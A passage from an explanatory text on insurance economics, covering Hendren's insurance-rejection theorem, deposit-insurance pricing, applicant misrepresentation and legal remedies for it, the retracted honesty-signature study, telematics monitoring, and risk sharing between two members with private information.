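The condition can hold only if there are people with probabilities of loss arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose the highest probability in the population is 0.9. People with that probability have nobody riskier to pay for, so an insurer can sell them full cover at their own fair price without attracting anyone else. Hendren points out that earlier theorists concluded that insurers would always sell some insurance because they had assumed a highest probability below 1.

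If probabilities in the running example are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, an insurer can profitably sell a little cover to people above 0.6, the riskiest third. If the probabilities extend to 0.99, the insurer can do so only for people above about 0.86, the riskiest eighth.

Insurance can be impossible even if nobody is practically certain to have a loss, provided each contract has to attract some minimum share of the population, for instance because contracts cost money to set up. The condition that rules out insurance then doesn't need to hold for the riskiest people, up to that share. If loss probabilities range up to 0.99 and every contract has to attract at least 15% of the population, no insurance is possible.

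### Measuring what rejected applicants know

To test the theorem, Hendren restates it in terms of a markup, the percentage above their own fair price that each type would have to pay to cover the cost of riskier people. The smallest markup across all types measures how large an obstacle private information is. Hendren calls it an *implicit tax* because a sales tax on premiums at the same rate would be an equal obstacle in a market without private information. In the running example, where probabilities range from 0 to 1, the implicit tax is 100%, which is also the largest markup that members are willing to pay.

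Researchers usually look for private information by checking whether people with more cover make more claims. This doesn't work for people who can't buy cover. Hendren instead used data from 1993 to 2008 from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. Interviewers asked people for the percent chance that they would move to a nursing home within five years, that their health would limit their work within ten years, and that they would live to a certain age, usually 10 to 15 years away. Later interviews recorded whether these events happened.

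Hendren then used insurers' guidelines for assessing applications to work out which of these people they would reject. The long-term care guidelines, which came from 18 of the 27 largest insurers, exclude people who have had a stroke, need help with everyday activities, have already had nursing care or are over 80. Disability insurers reject people with back conditions, severe obesity or diagnosed psychological conditions, and life insurers reject people who have had a stroke or currently have cancer. Hendren put people in a separate "uncertain" group when the survey didn't contain enough detail to tell whether they would be rejected.

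The survey answers are not reliable probabilities, since many people answered 0, 50 or 100, for example. Hendren's first test assumes only that people's answers contain no more information about their losses than they have. If the answers help to predict losses after controlling for everything an insurer would use to set the price, people must know something that the insurer doesn't.

Among people whom insurers would reject, the answers helped to predict losses in all three markets. In long-term care, 22.5% of this group entered a nursing home within five years. If we pick a member of the group at random, the riskier people who would look the same to an insurer were on average at least 3.6 percentage points more likely than that member to enter one. Among people whom insurers would accept, Hendren couldn't detect private information in any of the three markets after allowing for the factors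 insurers use in pricing.

The age limit in long-term care insurance is another test. Insurers reject everyone over 80, however healthy. Among people with no disqualifying health condition, answers start to predict nursing home entry at about that age, though the estimate for any single year of age is too imprecise to rule out zero predictive power.

Hendren's explanation is that there is "one way to be healthy" but many ways to be sick. A woman who has had a stroke may know whether her children will look after her and how hard she is willing to work at physical therapy. An insurer can find out about the stroke, but can't easily check the rest. This would also explain why companies don't reject applicants for annuities, which pay an income until death. The customers who cost the most are those who live unusually long, and few people know that they will.

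### Is the obstacle large enough?

Finding private information doesn't show that there is enough of it to close a market. To estimate the implicit tax, Hendren needed stronger assumptions. He assumed that people's true beliefs were right on average, and that their survey answers differed from those beliefs in particular ways, through bias, random error and rounding to 0, 50 or 100. The table gives the estimates, with the 5% and 95% confidence limits in brackets.

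| | Long-term care | Disability | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit tax for people insurers would reject | 82% (66–105%) | 66% (52–82%) | 42% (8–78%) |
| Implicit tax for people insurers would accept | 16% (0–36%) | 7% (0–84%) | 35% (0–70%) |

Hendren compares these implicit taxes with estimates of the markups people would accept. The evidence is strongest for long-term care, where work by Brown and Finkelstein suggests that most 65-year-olds wouldn't accept a markup above 60%. For disability, an earlier study put the acceptable markup between 46% and 109%, so the implicit tax of 66% may or may not be prohibitive. Hendren argues that these figures are probably too high, because the study measured changes in people's income, which varies more than their spending. There is no good estimate for life insurance, but a standard calculation that assumes a loss reduces spending by 10% gives an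 acceptable markup of 37%.

The life insurance results are much less convincing. The implicit tax is only slightly higher for people whom insurers would reject (42%) than for those they would accept (35%), and the difference is not statistically significant. A large market evidently operates despite the 35% tax, so it is hard to be confident that a 42% tax would prevent one.

There are other reasons for caution. The estimates leave out the riskiest 20% of each group because there are too few people near the top to measure the average risk above that point. This is reasonable if contracts need a minimum number of buyers, but without that requirement the theorem depends on the people left out. Life and disability insurers may also learn something from blood and urine tests that the survey doesn't include. Some people in the sample already had insurance, which might have changed their behavior.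 Excluding them barely changes the first test's results for long-term care, but for life insurance it removes more than 60% of the sample and most of the gap between the two groups.

The model also leaves out differences in how much people value insurance, and doesn't explain why people who now face rejection didn't buy a policy while they were healthy. Requiring everyone to buy insurance could make these people worse off if they didn't want a policy, but might help them if they couldn't afford one at the time.

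Within the model, rejecting these applicants is efficient given what insurers can observe. To cover them, someone has to subsidize the insurer or prevent lower-risk people from opting out. Hendren suggests that employers may do this when they subsidize group policies. More than 30% of US workers outside government have group disability insurance, while only 3% have an individual policy. Tax doesn't explain this difference, although it may in health insurance.

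### A more general condition

*Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (Attar, Mariotti and Salanié 2017), a comment on Hendren's paper, replaces "at least as risky" in his condition with "at least as eager to buy". It shows that a new insurer can enter a market profitably if and only if some type would pay more per unit of cover than the expected cost of serving everyone at least as eager. The two conditions are equivalent in Hendren's model, where people differ only in risk and riskier people are more eager to buy. But if some people are eager because they are cautious, the most eager buyers needn't be the most expensive to cover, and the obstacle to entry may be smaller.

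The condition also applies to markets where people already have insurance and can buy more from other companies. In the layered cover from the previous section, the first 48 units are priced at 0.23 each and further units at 0.5. Low-risk customers who have bought 48 units value another at only 0.23, while high-risk customers who have topped up to full cover value another at 0.5, which is what it would cost. A new insurer therefore has no profitable cover to sell. Attar and his co-authors note that this allows tests for adverse selection in working markets as well as in closed ones.

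### Why fair premiums can't sort competitive banks

Private information can also block a market whose customers are firms. Governments insure bank deposits so that savers don't have to worry about their bank failing. The bank pays a premium, and if its assets end up worth less than its deposits, the insurer makes up the difference. A bank's type is the risk of its loans, which it knows better than the insurer does. If all banks pay the same premium, the risky ones pay too little.

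An insurer might try to separate safe banks from risky ones with a menu that offers a lower premium to banks that hold more capital. Capital is shareholders' own money, which absorbs losses before the insurer has to pay. The insurer hopes that only safe banks will choose to hold more of it. *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* (Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor, 1992) shows that in a competitive, deregulated market no such menu can be both incentive compatible and fairly priced for risk, unless banks receive a subsidy tied to their deposits. The same is true of other ways of sorting banks. The only exception is when the insurer is the least risk-averse party in the economy.

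Suppose two banks each have assets of 100, funded by 90 of deposits and 10 of capital, that there is no interest, and that everyone values a gamble at its average payoff. The safe bank's assets will be worth either 120 or 80, with even odds. The risky bank's will be worth either 200 or nothing, also with even odds. If the safe bank fails, the insurer pays its depositors 10, and if the risky bank fails, the insurer pays its depositors 90, so the fair premiums are 5 and 45. If the risky bank is honest, its shareholders put in 10 of capital and 45 for the premium, and get back 110 half the time, so they break even. If it claims to be safe, they pay a premium of only 5 and gain 40 on average.

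The insurer could require any bank claiming to be safe to hold 40 of capital and only 60 of deposits. The safe bank then can't fail and its fair premium is zero, but the risky bank still gains 30 by lying. With 90 of capital it gains 5, and the gain disappears only when the bank takes no deposits. Shareholders don't mind supplying more capital, since it earns a fair return wherever they put it. Holding more only reduces the amount of underpriced insurance they can get.

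High-risk people in the Rothschild–Stiglitz market buy honestly because choosing the cheap policy would lose them most of the protection that full cover gives. By contrast, bank shareholders who are just breaking even gain nothing from fairly priced insurance, so the insurer has nothing to withhold from a bank that lies. This may also explain the exception to Chan and colleagues' result. If the insurer minds risk less than the banks' owners do, a premium that is fair to the insurer is a bargain for the banks.

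Craine (1995), in *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance and Bank Charter Policy*, explains why banks may not want to take part in deposit insurance. In this model, which closely follows that of Chan and colleagues, banks earn extra returns from knowing their borrowers, but their lending becomes less valuable if they take too much risk. Insured banks do take too much, because the insurer bears part of the losses. The insurer expects this and charges for it, so the shareholders don't profit from the extra risk, but they are still tempted to take it once the bank has paid the premium. Suppose a bank's lending would be worth 6 to its owners if they financed it themselves, and 4 if they used insured deposits. The bank will accept deposits only if they bring in a profit of at least 2, and competition may have removed that profit.

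### Replies to the impossibility result

How much the result matters depends partly on whether banks earn profits on deposits. *Fair pricing of deposit insurance* (Freixas and Rochet, 1995) shows that fair premiums become possible once banks have an economic reason to manage the public's deposits. In Craine's model, the reason is that savers have no perfect substitute for an insured account. If too few banks offer one, savers accept lower interest until deposits become profitable enough. Craine cites several studies that found banks earning monopoly profits on such accounts, which suggests that the zero-profit assumption is too strong. But savers then pay for the arrangement through lower interest, and banks still take too much risk.

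Freixas and Rochet also argue that fair premiums are never desirable because of adverse selection. The best premium schedule in their model balances the cost of adverse selection against the cost of what they call "unfair competition".

A regulator may also know more than what banks report. In *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance, Incentive Compatible Regulations, and Bank Asset Choices* (Yoon and Mazumdar, 1996), the banking industry is still competitive, but the regulator can see the interest rates that banks charge on loans. The regulator can't see the quality of the loans, but can set capital requirements that lead banks to charge less on better ones. Competition then makes banks indifferent between all loans above a minimum quality and unwilling to make any below it. Fair premiums work under these rules, and the regulator can raise the minimum by making the capital requirements stricter.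 In *State-Contingent Regulatory Mechanisms and Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance* (Nagarajan and Sealey, 1998), the regulator sets the price of insurance afterwards, according to how well the bank has done relative to the market. This can fully solve the problem of either hidden risk-taking or hidden types without a subsidy, but when both are present it works only under certain conditions.

Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, object that the models behind the impossibility result let banks raise capital at no extra cost but don't let them buy risk-free bonds. In a shorter version with the same title, Kupiec and O'Brien (1998) prove that if banks can do both, a simple solution is for them to put all their insured deposits into government bonds and finance their loans with capital. The insurer never has to pay, so the fair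 premium is zero, and the scheme needs neither a subsidy nor profits on deposits. Craine's own proposal is similar. It would let funds that hold only publicly traded securities offer insured accounts, leaving ordinary lenders to raise money privately.

In practice, raising capital is expensive. In Kupiec and O'Brien's numerical illustration, it costs 20 cents per dollar, and a bank that has to finance all its loans with capital raised at that cost may turn down good ones. The best capital requirement then differs from bank to bank, and the regulator can set it only by knowing as much about each bank as its managers do. Kupiec and O'Brien doubt that incentive compatible menus can solve this problem, because real banks differ in many more ways than the models allow.

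*Optimal Regulation of a Fully Insured Deposit Banking System* (Freixas and Gabillon, 1996) drops the requirement that premiums be fair. Banks in its model differ in how valuable their loans are, and can't change how risky they are. If the regulator knew each bank's quality, it would charge fair premiums and impose no capital requirements. When quality is hidden, the best scheme includes a subsidy to the banking industry, even though taxpayers' money has a social cost. Low-quality banks pay a high premium and face no capital requirement, while high-quality banks may accept a capital requirement in exchange for a lower premium. Freixas and Gabillon also find that requiring banks to hold risk-free assets is never efficient. Their conclusion is the opposite of Kupiec and O'Brien's in the costless-capital case, partly because each bank in Freixas and Gabillon's model has a fixed amount of assets,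 so buying bonds leaves it with less to lend.

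## Checking what applicants say before cover begins

An insurer that relies only on a menu of policies learns about risk from what customers choose. Most insurers also ask questions. An application for life insurance usually covers smoking, weight and past illness, and the insurer can test some of the answers before it sets a price. It can check others after a claim and refuse to pay if one was false. If checks made lying impossible, the insurer in the running example could sell low-risk customers full cover for 15, instead of limiting them to 12.9 of cover to keep high-risk customers away.

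### How often applicants misstate their risk

Smoking is the best-documented case, because the body turns nicotine into cotinine, which urine tests can detect. Tobacco users in the US typically pay two to four times as much for life insurance as other people. In *Demographic Predictors of False Negative Self-Reported Tobacco Use Status*, Palmier, Lanzrath and colleagues (2014) compared the answers of 6.2 million applicants between 1999 and 2012 with their urine test results. Of those who tested positive, 19.3% had denied using tobacco or nicotine, although applicants generally knew they would be tested.

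Money doesn't fully explain these denials. The share of applicants who denied using tobacco despite testing positive rose from 17% for policies of up to $100,000 to 24% at $500,000, but hardly changed above that. Denial was more common among applicants under 30 or over 60, and in states where few applicants tested positive. Palmier and colleagues suggest that stigma matters too, and that some occasional users sincerely don't think of themselves as users. Of the people who denied using tobacco, 27% had results just above the test's cutoff, compared with 12% of those who admitted it. This could reflect occasional use or regular smokers who tried to abstain before the test.

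Denial seems to have become more common since. ExamOne (2022), the laboratory company that supplied the data for that study, reports that one in five tobacco users denied their use in 2015 and about one in three did in 2022. Rigatti (2024), in *Cotinine Levels and Smoker Misrepresentation Over Time*, used 6.7 million samples that another laboratory tested between 2014 and 2021, and found the share approaching half. Both companies sell tests to insurers, so they benefit if the problem looks large. Insurers also tested a shrinking share of applicants over this period, which may have encouraged people to lie but may also have changed the mix of people tested.

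An applicant can give a false answer without lying. Palmier and Lanzrath report in *To Tell the Truth* that 18% of obese applicants in 2016 gave a height and weight that would put them below the threshold for obesity. Most people know roughly what they weigh. But 72% of applicants with hepatitis C also denied having it, and many people carry the virus for years without knowing.

Drivers tend to understate how far they drive. Verisk's *The magnitude of the mileage problem in personal auto* compares owners' estimates for about 153,000 vehicles with odometer readings. About two-thirds of the estimates were too low, and under-reporting averaged 3,177 miles a year. If all the errors were innocent, about as many estimates should have been too high as too low.

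### When only some lies are possible

A test may rule out some lies but not others. In the earlier example of a medical test, high-risk applicants could pass as medium-risk and medium-risk applicants as low-risk, but high-risk applicants couldn't pass as low-risk, and the insurer could reach its goal only by letting the medium risks misreport. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) model such cases by giving each type t a set M(t) of reports it can make, and work out when the revelation principle still holds. It holds if, whenever t can pass as t′ and t′ can pass as t″, t can also pass as t″. The medical test example doesn't meet this condition.

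With just two types, the condition always holds. The running example can therefore keep to mechanisms that make honesty pay.

### How much checking deters a lie

Many answers are too expensive to verify for every applicant. It is cheaper to wait and check only the people who make a claim. In the running example, an honest high-risk customer pays 37.5 for full cover and has 62.5 for certain, a utility of 7.91. A high-risk customer who claims to be low-risk pays 15 and has 85 if nothing happens. After a loss, the insurer checks with probability q. If it checks, it refuses the claim and keeps the premium, which leaves the customer with 10. The expected utility of lying is

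0.5√85 + 0.5[(1 − q)√85 + q√10] = 9.22 − 3.03q,

so lying pays unless the insurer checks at least 43% of claims.

Legal systems differ in what they let an insurer do when it finds a false answer. *Optimal Rules of Negligent Misrepresentation in Insurance Contract Law* (Lando, 2016) compares several rules, and the table shows how they apply to the running example.

| What the insurer does when it finds a false answer | Liar's wealth after a loss, if checked | Share of claims it must check |
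|---|---|---|
| Refuses the claim and keeps the premium | 10 | 43% |
| Refuses the claim but returns the premium | 25 | 62% |
| Refuses the claim only if the hidden risk caused the loss, and keeps the premium | 10 or 85 | 72% |
| Pays in proportion to the premium | 40 | 91% |
| Pays the claim minus the missing premium | 62.5 | No share is enough |

Under the proportional rule, a liar who paid 15 instead of 37.5 gets 40% of the claim, or 30. If the insurer checks every claim, the liar has in effect bought 30 of cover at the fair high-risk price, and a risk-averse person would rather have full cover at that price. Deducting the missing premium from the payout instead doesn't deter anyone, because a liar ends up no worse off than an honest customer after a loss and keeps the savings if there is no loss.

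People whom the insurer would reject are harder to deter from lying. If they tell the truth, they get no insurance, which gives a high-risk person a utility of only 7.5. Even if the insurer refuses the claim and keeps the premium when it finds a lie, it has to check 57% of claims to make them apply honestly.

If each check costs 5 and the insurer can commit to making enough of them, low-risk customers can buy full cover for about 15.4. That leaves them with 84.6, compared with the equivalent of 82.5 under the separate policies that rely on partial cover.

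### Why some applicants still lie

That promise is hard to keep. If the threat of checks deters lying, only low-risk people buy the low-risk policy, and every check wastes 5. When a claim arrives, the insurer would rather pay it without checking, and high-risk applicants who expect this will lie. Picard (2009), in *Costly risk verification without commitment in competitive insurance markets*, models this problem. In his model, applicants have a duty to reveal their risk honestly. Insurers can pay to verify a claimant's type and void the policy if the claimant lied, but they cannot commit in advance to how often they will check.

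If nobody lied, insurers would stop checking, but then every high-risk applicant would lie. As a result, some applicants lie and insurers check some claims. Suppose the low-risk policy gives full cover. A check costs the insurer 5 and saves it 75 if the claimant lied, so checking breaks even when one in 15 claims on that policy comes from a liar. The insurer checks about 42% of claims, which leaves high-risk applicants indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

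If half of all customers are low-risk, about 3% of the high-risk customers lie. If 90% are low-risk, about 26% of the high-risk customers lie, because more people can lie before checks become worthwhile when more applicants are truthfully claiming to be low-risk. When fewer than one customer in 36 is high-risk, checks aren't worthwhile even if all the high-risk customers lie.

Low-risk customers pay for the liars and the checks, so the policy costs 15.6 and leaves them with 84.4. This is slightly worse than if the insurer could commit, but much better than partial cover. The policy can also make the market more stable. When 90% of customers were low-risk, a newcomer could draw customers away from the separate policies by offering everyone the same partial cover. Low-risk customers would now turn that offer down, because at cost it is worth 83.2 to them. According to Lando, the economic literature,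 including Picard's paper, has favored strict rules partly because they allow an equilibrium to exist in more circumstances.

Strictness also affects how many people lie when the insurer can't commit to checking. Under the proportional rule, catching a liar saves the insurer only 45, so checks cost more than they save until one claim in nine is from a liar.

### Honest mistakes

Refusing a claim can punish people who meant to tell the truth. Lando describes *Henwood v. Prudential Insurance*, a Canadian case from 1967. A woman who had seen a psychiatrist about emotional problems as a teenager later applied for life insurance and denied having any "nervous or mental disorder". She died in a car accident that had nothing to do with her answer, but the court voided the policy.

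Lando reports two defenses of strict rules. Gravelle argued in 1991 that people who know they might be mistaken may still prefer a strict policy, because it deters dishonest applicants and so lowers the premium. Dixit and Picard found in 2003 that strict rules are best if people are rarely wrong about their own risk. Lando replies that a lenient rule can be more efficient when people make mistakes and checks are cheap.

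In the running example, suppose a high-risk customer mistakenly believes they are low-risk and buys the low-risk policy. An insurer can deter deliberate liars either by checking 62% of claims and returning the premium, or by checking 91% and paying in proportion. The mistaken customer's expected utility is the same under both rules, since each makes the policy just unattractive enough to deter a high-risk liar. But proportional payment is less of a gamble for the customer, so the insurer can provide that utility more cheaply, paying an average of 34.2 after a loss instead of 37.6. If this saves more than the extra checks cost, everyone's premium can fall.

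Someone also has to prove whether a false answer was a lie. Dixit and Picard concluded that if proof costs both sides the same, the insurer should have to provide it, because customers can't insure themselves against the cost of proving their innocence.

### Graded remedies in the UK

British consumers used to have a duty to volunteer everything a "prudent insurer" would consider relevant, even if the insurer didn't ask. The Law Commission's *Consumer Insurance Law* recommended abolishing this duty and leaving insurers to ask for what they want to know. The *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012*, in force since April 2013, replaced it with a duty to take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation.

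The standard is what a reasonable consumer would do, which depends partly on how clear and specific the insurer's questions were. If the insurer knew or should have known about a customer's particular circumstances, those count too. A dishonest answer always breaches the duty. The insurer can have a remedy only if the customer breached the duty and the insurer shows that, without the misrepresentation, it would have refused cover or offered different terms.

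The remedy then depends on the customer's state of mind. A misrepresentation is "deliberate or reckless" if the customer knew it was untrue or misleading, or didn't care whether it was, and knew the matter was relevant to the insurer, or didn't care whether it was. Any other breach is "careless".

| Customer's conduct | What the insurer may do about a claim |
|---|---|
| Took reasonable care | Nothing: it must pay in full |
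| Careless, and the insurer would have refused cover | Void the policy and refuse all claims, but it must return the premiums |
| Careless, and the insurer would have set other terms | Apply those terms |
| Careless, and the insurer would have charged more | Reduce the payment in proportion to the premium |
| Deliberate or reckless | Void the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premiums, unless keeping them would be unfair |

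If an insurer would have charged more and set different terms had it known the truth, it can apply both remedies. If it discovers a careless misrepresentation before there is a claim, it can notify the customer that it will apply these remedies in future, or end the policy with reasonable notice and refund the unused premium. It can't end a life insurance policy in this way. Insurers can't write harsher rules into their contracts.

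The insurer has to prove that a misrepresentation was deliberate or reckless. The Act makes this easier by presuming, unless the customer shows otherwise, that the customer had the knowledge of a reasonable consumer and knew that anything the insurer asked about clearly and specifically was relevant. An insurer that wants to rely on a misrepresentation being deliberate or reckless must also specifically plead that it was, according to a 2021 case cited in Insurance Law Monthly's *Presentation of the risk*.

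Lying is harder to deter when intent is hard to prove. Suppose the insurer in the running example can prove intent for only half of the lies it finds, and the other liars receive the proportional payment. It then has to check 59% of claims, up from 43%, to deter high-risk customers from lying.

### The signature at the top of the form

A much cheaper idea was to move the signature. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people answer more honestly if they sign a promise of honesty before filling in a form instead of afterwards. The evidence came from two small laboratory experiments and a field experiment with 13,488 policies at a US car insurer. Customers reported their odometer readings, and the researchers calculated how far they had driven since an earlier reading. Those who signed at the top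 appeared to have driven about 2,400 miles (10.3%) more than those who signed at the bottom. Higher mileage usually means a higher premium, so the researchers took this as a sign of honesty. Governments around the world tried to put the idea into practice.

Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six new experiments with a total of 5,794 people and found no effect. One repeated an original laboratory experiment with 1,235 participants instead of 101. All five original researchers worked on the new paper. The team also noticed that the two groups of car owners had differed by about 15,000 miles in the odometer readings they had given before the experiment began. They suggested that the insurer might not have assigned people to the groups at random, and published the data.

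Anonymous researchers found a worse problem in the data and published the evidence with the blog Data Colada in 2021. The distances driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, with none higher, so as many people had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000. Many customers had rounded their earlier readings to the nearest hundred or thousand, but the later readings showed no sign of rounding. Half of the records were near-copies of the other half, with up to 1,000 miles added to each earlier reading, and the copied readings for customers' first cars were in a different font.

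Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data, probably with a random number generator. Only one of the researchers had contact with the insurer, and the data don't show whether that researcher, someone in his laboratory or someone at the insurer was responsible. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021.

Promises of honesty may still help. Kristal and colleagues mainly compared signing at the top with signing at the bottom. One of their experiments also included people who didn't sign at all and found no difference, but the researchers say they don't have enough evidence to judge whether signing helps. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven preregistered studies, finds that written oaths may make people slightly more honest.

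### Monitoring how people drive

Car insurers can also measure driving directly. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a large US insurer that invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking. Customers received a small discount for signing up, and the insurer adjusted their later premiums based on how they had driven.

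Monitored drivers had fewer accidents, but this could be because safer drivers signed up or because people drove more carefully while the insurer was watching. To separate the two, Jin and Vasserman followed the same drivers after monitoring ended and compared the change in their claims with the change among unmonitored drivers. The monitored drivers' claims rose by about 0.009 more per six months. Most drivers had the device for only part of the first six months. After adjusting for this, Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring made them about 30% safer while it lasted.

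During the first six months, monitored and unmonitored drivers differed by 0.014 claims per driver. Changed behavior therefore explains about 64% of the difference, and selection explains the rest. The monitoring score also reflected lasting differences in risk. In the following six months, drivers who scored in the best fifth were 60% safer than unmonitored drivers, while those in the worst fifth were 40% riskier. These results are for volunteers, who may be better able to change their driving than people who refused monitoring.

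Only about 10–20% of new customers completed the voluntary monitoring program. In theory, almost all drivers could end up monitored, because each time the safest drivers leave the unmonitored group, the price for the rest goes up and more of them have reason to leave. But Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver dislikes being monitored as much as losing $93, counting the loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully and the trouble of deciding. Competition also kept the insurer from charging unmonitored drivers much more, because they could have gone elsewhere. Even so, customers and the insurer together gained $13.30 per customer per year from the program, mostly from safer driving.

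Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* reports that nine of the ten largest US car insurers now offer monitoring and most insurers give few details of what they collect. Some may use the data to raise a driver's premium. Drivers who value their privacy can usually refuse, but if enough safe drivers signed up, insurers could treat refusal as a sign of risk and charge more for it.

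Jin and Vasserman's model predicts that requiring insurers to share monitoring data with competitors would leave customers worse off overall, even though a safe driver could then get a discount from any insurer. An insurer offers discounts to drivers who agree to monitoring and recovers the cost from the customers it keeps. If competitors could use the data too, it would offer smaller discounts, and fewer people would agree to be monitored.

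## Two members sharing risk without an outside insurer

Two people who insure each other have no outside capital, so whatever a sharing rule gives one must come from the other. Bourlès and Henriet work out the best rule for such a pair when each member privately knows whether they are low-risk or high-risk.

### The designer's constraints

The two members are equally risk-averse, and their losses are independent. After each member learns their own type, a neutral designer who knows neither type proposes a rule for dividing their total wealth. The members decide whether to join, and they report their types. Then any losses happen, and the designer enforces the rule. The designer represents bargaining between equals, so it gives both members the same weight and maximizes the sum of their expected utilities.

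Let λ be the share of low-risk people in the population, and let x(r, s, ω) be the final wealth of a member who reports type r to a partner who reports s, when ω describes who has had a loss. The two members' final wealth must add up to their total wealth in every ω. If the partner is honest, a member of type t who reports r has an expected utility of

U(r | t) = Σₛ m(s) Σ_ω P(ω | t, s) √x(r, s, ω),

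where m(s) is the chance that the partner is of type s, which is λ for low-risk and 1 − λ for high-risk. With L for low-risk and H for high-risk, the rule must satisfy

- U(L | L) ≥ U(H | L) and U(H | H) ≥ U(L | H), so that neither type gains by lying;
- U(L | L) ≥ 9 and U(H | H) ≥ 7.5, so that both types join.

These constraints average over the partner's possible types, so the rule only has to be Bayesian incentive compatible, not strategy-proof.

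### When members accept an equal split

An equal split ignores what members report, so nobody can gain by lying. The only difficulty is getting low-risk members to join. Compared with staying alone, an equal split raises a member's utility by √62.5 − √25 = 2.91 if only that member has a loss, and lowers it by √100 − √62.5 = 2.09 if only the partner does. Otherwise it changes nothing. A member with a probability of loss p therefore accepts a partner with a probability q if p(1 − q) × 2.91 is at least (1 − p)q × 2.09, or in general if

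[u(62.5) − u(25)] / [u(100) − u(62.5)] ≥ (1 − p)q / [p(1 − q)].

The left side is an index of risk aversion. It is 1 for a risk-neutral member and about 1.39 with square-root utility. The right side is the chance that only the partner has a loss, divided by the chance that only the member does. For a low-risk member with a partner known to be high-risk, it is (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.2 × 0.5) = 4, which exceeds 1.39, so the low-risk member refuses. An equal split would reduce their expected utility from 9 to 8.45.

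More cautious people might accept. If members valued a final wealth of w at −1/w, the index would be exactly 4 and the low-risk member would be indifferent. Relative risk aversion is 0.5 for square-root utility and 2 for −1/w. Bourlès and Henriet note that economists tend to put the real figure above 1, so the example probably overstates how reluctant low-risk people are to share.

When types are public and the low-risk member refuses an equal split, the designer offers them a larger fraction of the total. In the running example, a 56.7% share brings their utility back to 9. The high-risk member's utility is 7.87, which is still higher than it would be alone. The mutuality principle holds because the fractions are the same in every outcome.

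When types are private, the low-risk member faces a different decision, because the partner may be low-risk too. Since losses are independent, the value of an equal split depends only on the partner's average probability of loss, which replaces q in the condition. With p = 0.2, the condition holds if this average is no higher than about 0.26, which requires at least 81% of people to be low-risk. With logarithmic utility, which is 1 on the same scale, 57% is enough.

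Privacy can therefore make equal sharing possible where public information would prevent it. Suppose 90% of people are low-risk. If types are public, a high-risk member who meets a low-risk one gets only 43.3% of the total. If types are private, everyone shares equally. Low-risk members then do slightly worse on average than they would with public types (9.06 against 9.12), and high-risk members do much better (8.38 against 7.85). To someone who doesn't yet know their own type, the private arrangement is worth the same as a guaranteed 80.89, and the public one the same as a guaranteed 80.83.

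The gain is small, but it shows that information can make it impossible to insure against turning out to be high-risk. *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information* (Eckwert and Zilcha, 2003) calls this the Hirshleifer effect, in which information that arrives before people trade limits the risks they can share. *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) gives conditions under which better information makes everyone in a competitive market worse off.

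### Why the public-information rule fails

Suppose that only half of people are low-risk. The average probability of loss is then 0.35, and low-risk members refuse an equal split even when they don't know their partner's type. The designer could try the rule that works when types are public. Under that rule, members who report the same type split equally, and otherwise the member who reports low risk gets 56.7%.

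Under this rule, a high-risk member would lie and claim to be low-risk. If the partner is low-risk, the lie raises the member's share from 43.3% to 50% and the member's expected utility from 7.87 to 8.45. If the partner is high-risk, the lie raises the member's share from 50% to 56.7% and the member's expected utility from 7.70 to 8.20. The designer therefore has to make the lie less attractive in both cases.

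### How unequal sharing deters a lie

The best rule still splits wealth equally between two members who both report high risk. If both report low risk and only one has a loss, the member without a loss gets 86.8 and the other gets 38.2, instead of 62.5 each.

This lowers expected utility only slightly, from 9.13 to 9.08, when two honest low-risk members meet, because each is equally likely to be the one with a loss. A high-risk member who lies to a low-risk partner is the only one with a loss 40% of the time, and the partner 10% of the time, so the liar's expected utility falls further, from 8.45 to 7.90. As in the Rothschild–Stiglitz market, giving up some cover hurts the low-risk type less than it hurts someone posing as low-risk.

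High-risk members still have a reason to lie, because they might meet another high-risk member. The rule therefore also changes the split between members who report different types. The table shows the low-risk member's final wealth first and the high-risk member's second.

| Who has a loss | Types public | Types private |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 113.4 / 86.6 | 118.1 / 81.9 |
| Only the high-risk member | 70.9 / 54.1 | 73.8 / 51.2 |
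| Only the low-risk member | 70.9 / 54.1 | 48.6 / 76.4 |
| Both | 28.3 / 21.7 | 19.4 / 30.6 |

A member who reports low risk to a high-risk partner now gets 59% of the total if they have no loss and 39% if they have one. An honest low-risk member gets the smaller share one time in five, but a high-risk member who claims to be low-risk gets it half the time.

The mutuality principle no longer holds, because when only one house burns, how the two members share the loss now depends on whose house it was. Bourlès and Henriet prove that the principle fails whenever low-risk members would refuse an equal split with an unknown partner, whatever the shape of the utility function.

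One member also pays the other when both have the same outcome. The high-risk member pays 18.1 if neither has a loss, and the low-risk member pays 5.6 if both do. If types were public, the high-risk member would pay in both cases, so private information reverses the payment when both have a loss. The low-risk member accepts this because a high-risk and a low-risk member both have a loss only 10% of the time, and because the low-risk member may get a low-risk partner instead.

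Bourlès and Henriet could not establish the full pattern for every utility function, but they solved the problem for a broad family that includes the logarithm and, just barely, the square root. In most insurance models, theorists can use a standard argument to show that only the high-risk type is tempted to lie. That argument fails here because payments enter through the utility function and each type has a different alternative to joining.

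The rule makes honesty the better choice only on average over the partner's possible risk levels. A high-risk member who found out that their partner was also high-risk would do very slightly better by lying (7.708 against 7.703). A low-risk member who found out that their partner was high-risk would want to leave, because they would get only 8.92 under the rule.

### Who bears the cost

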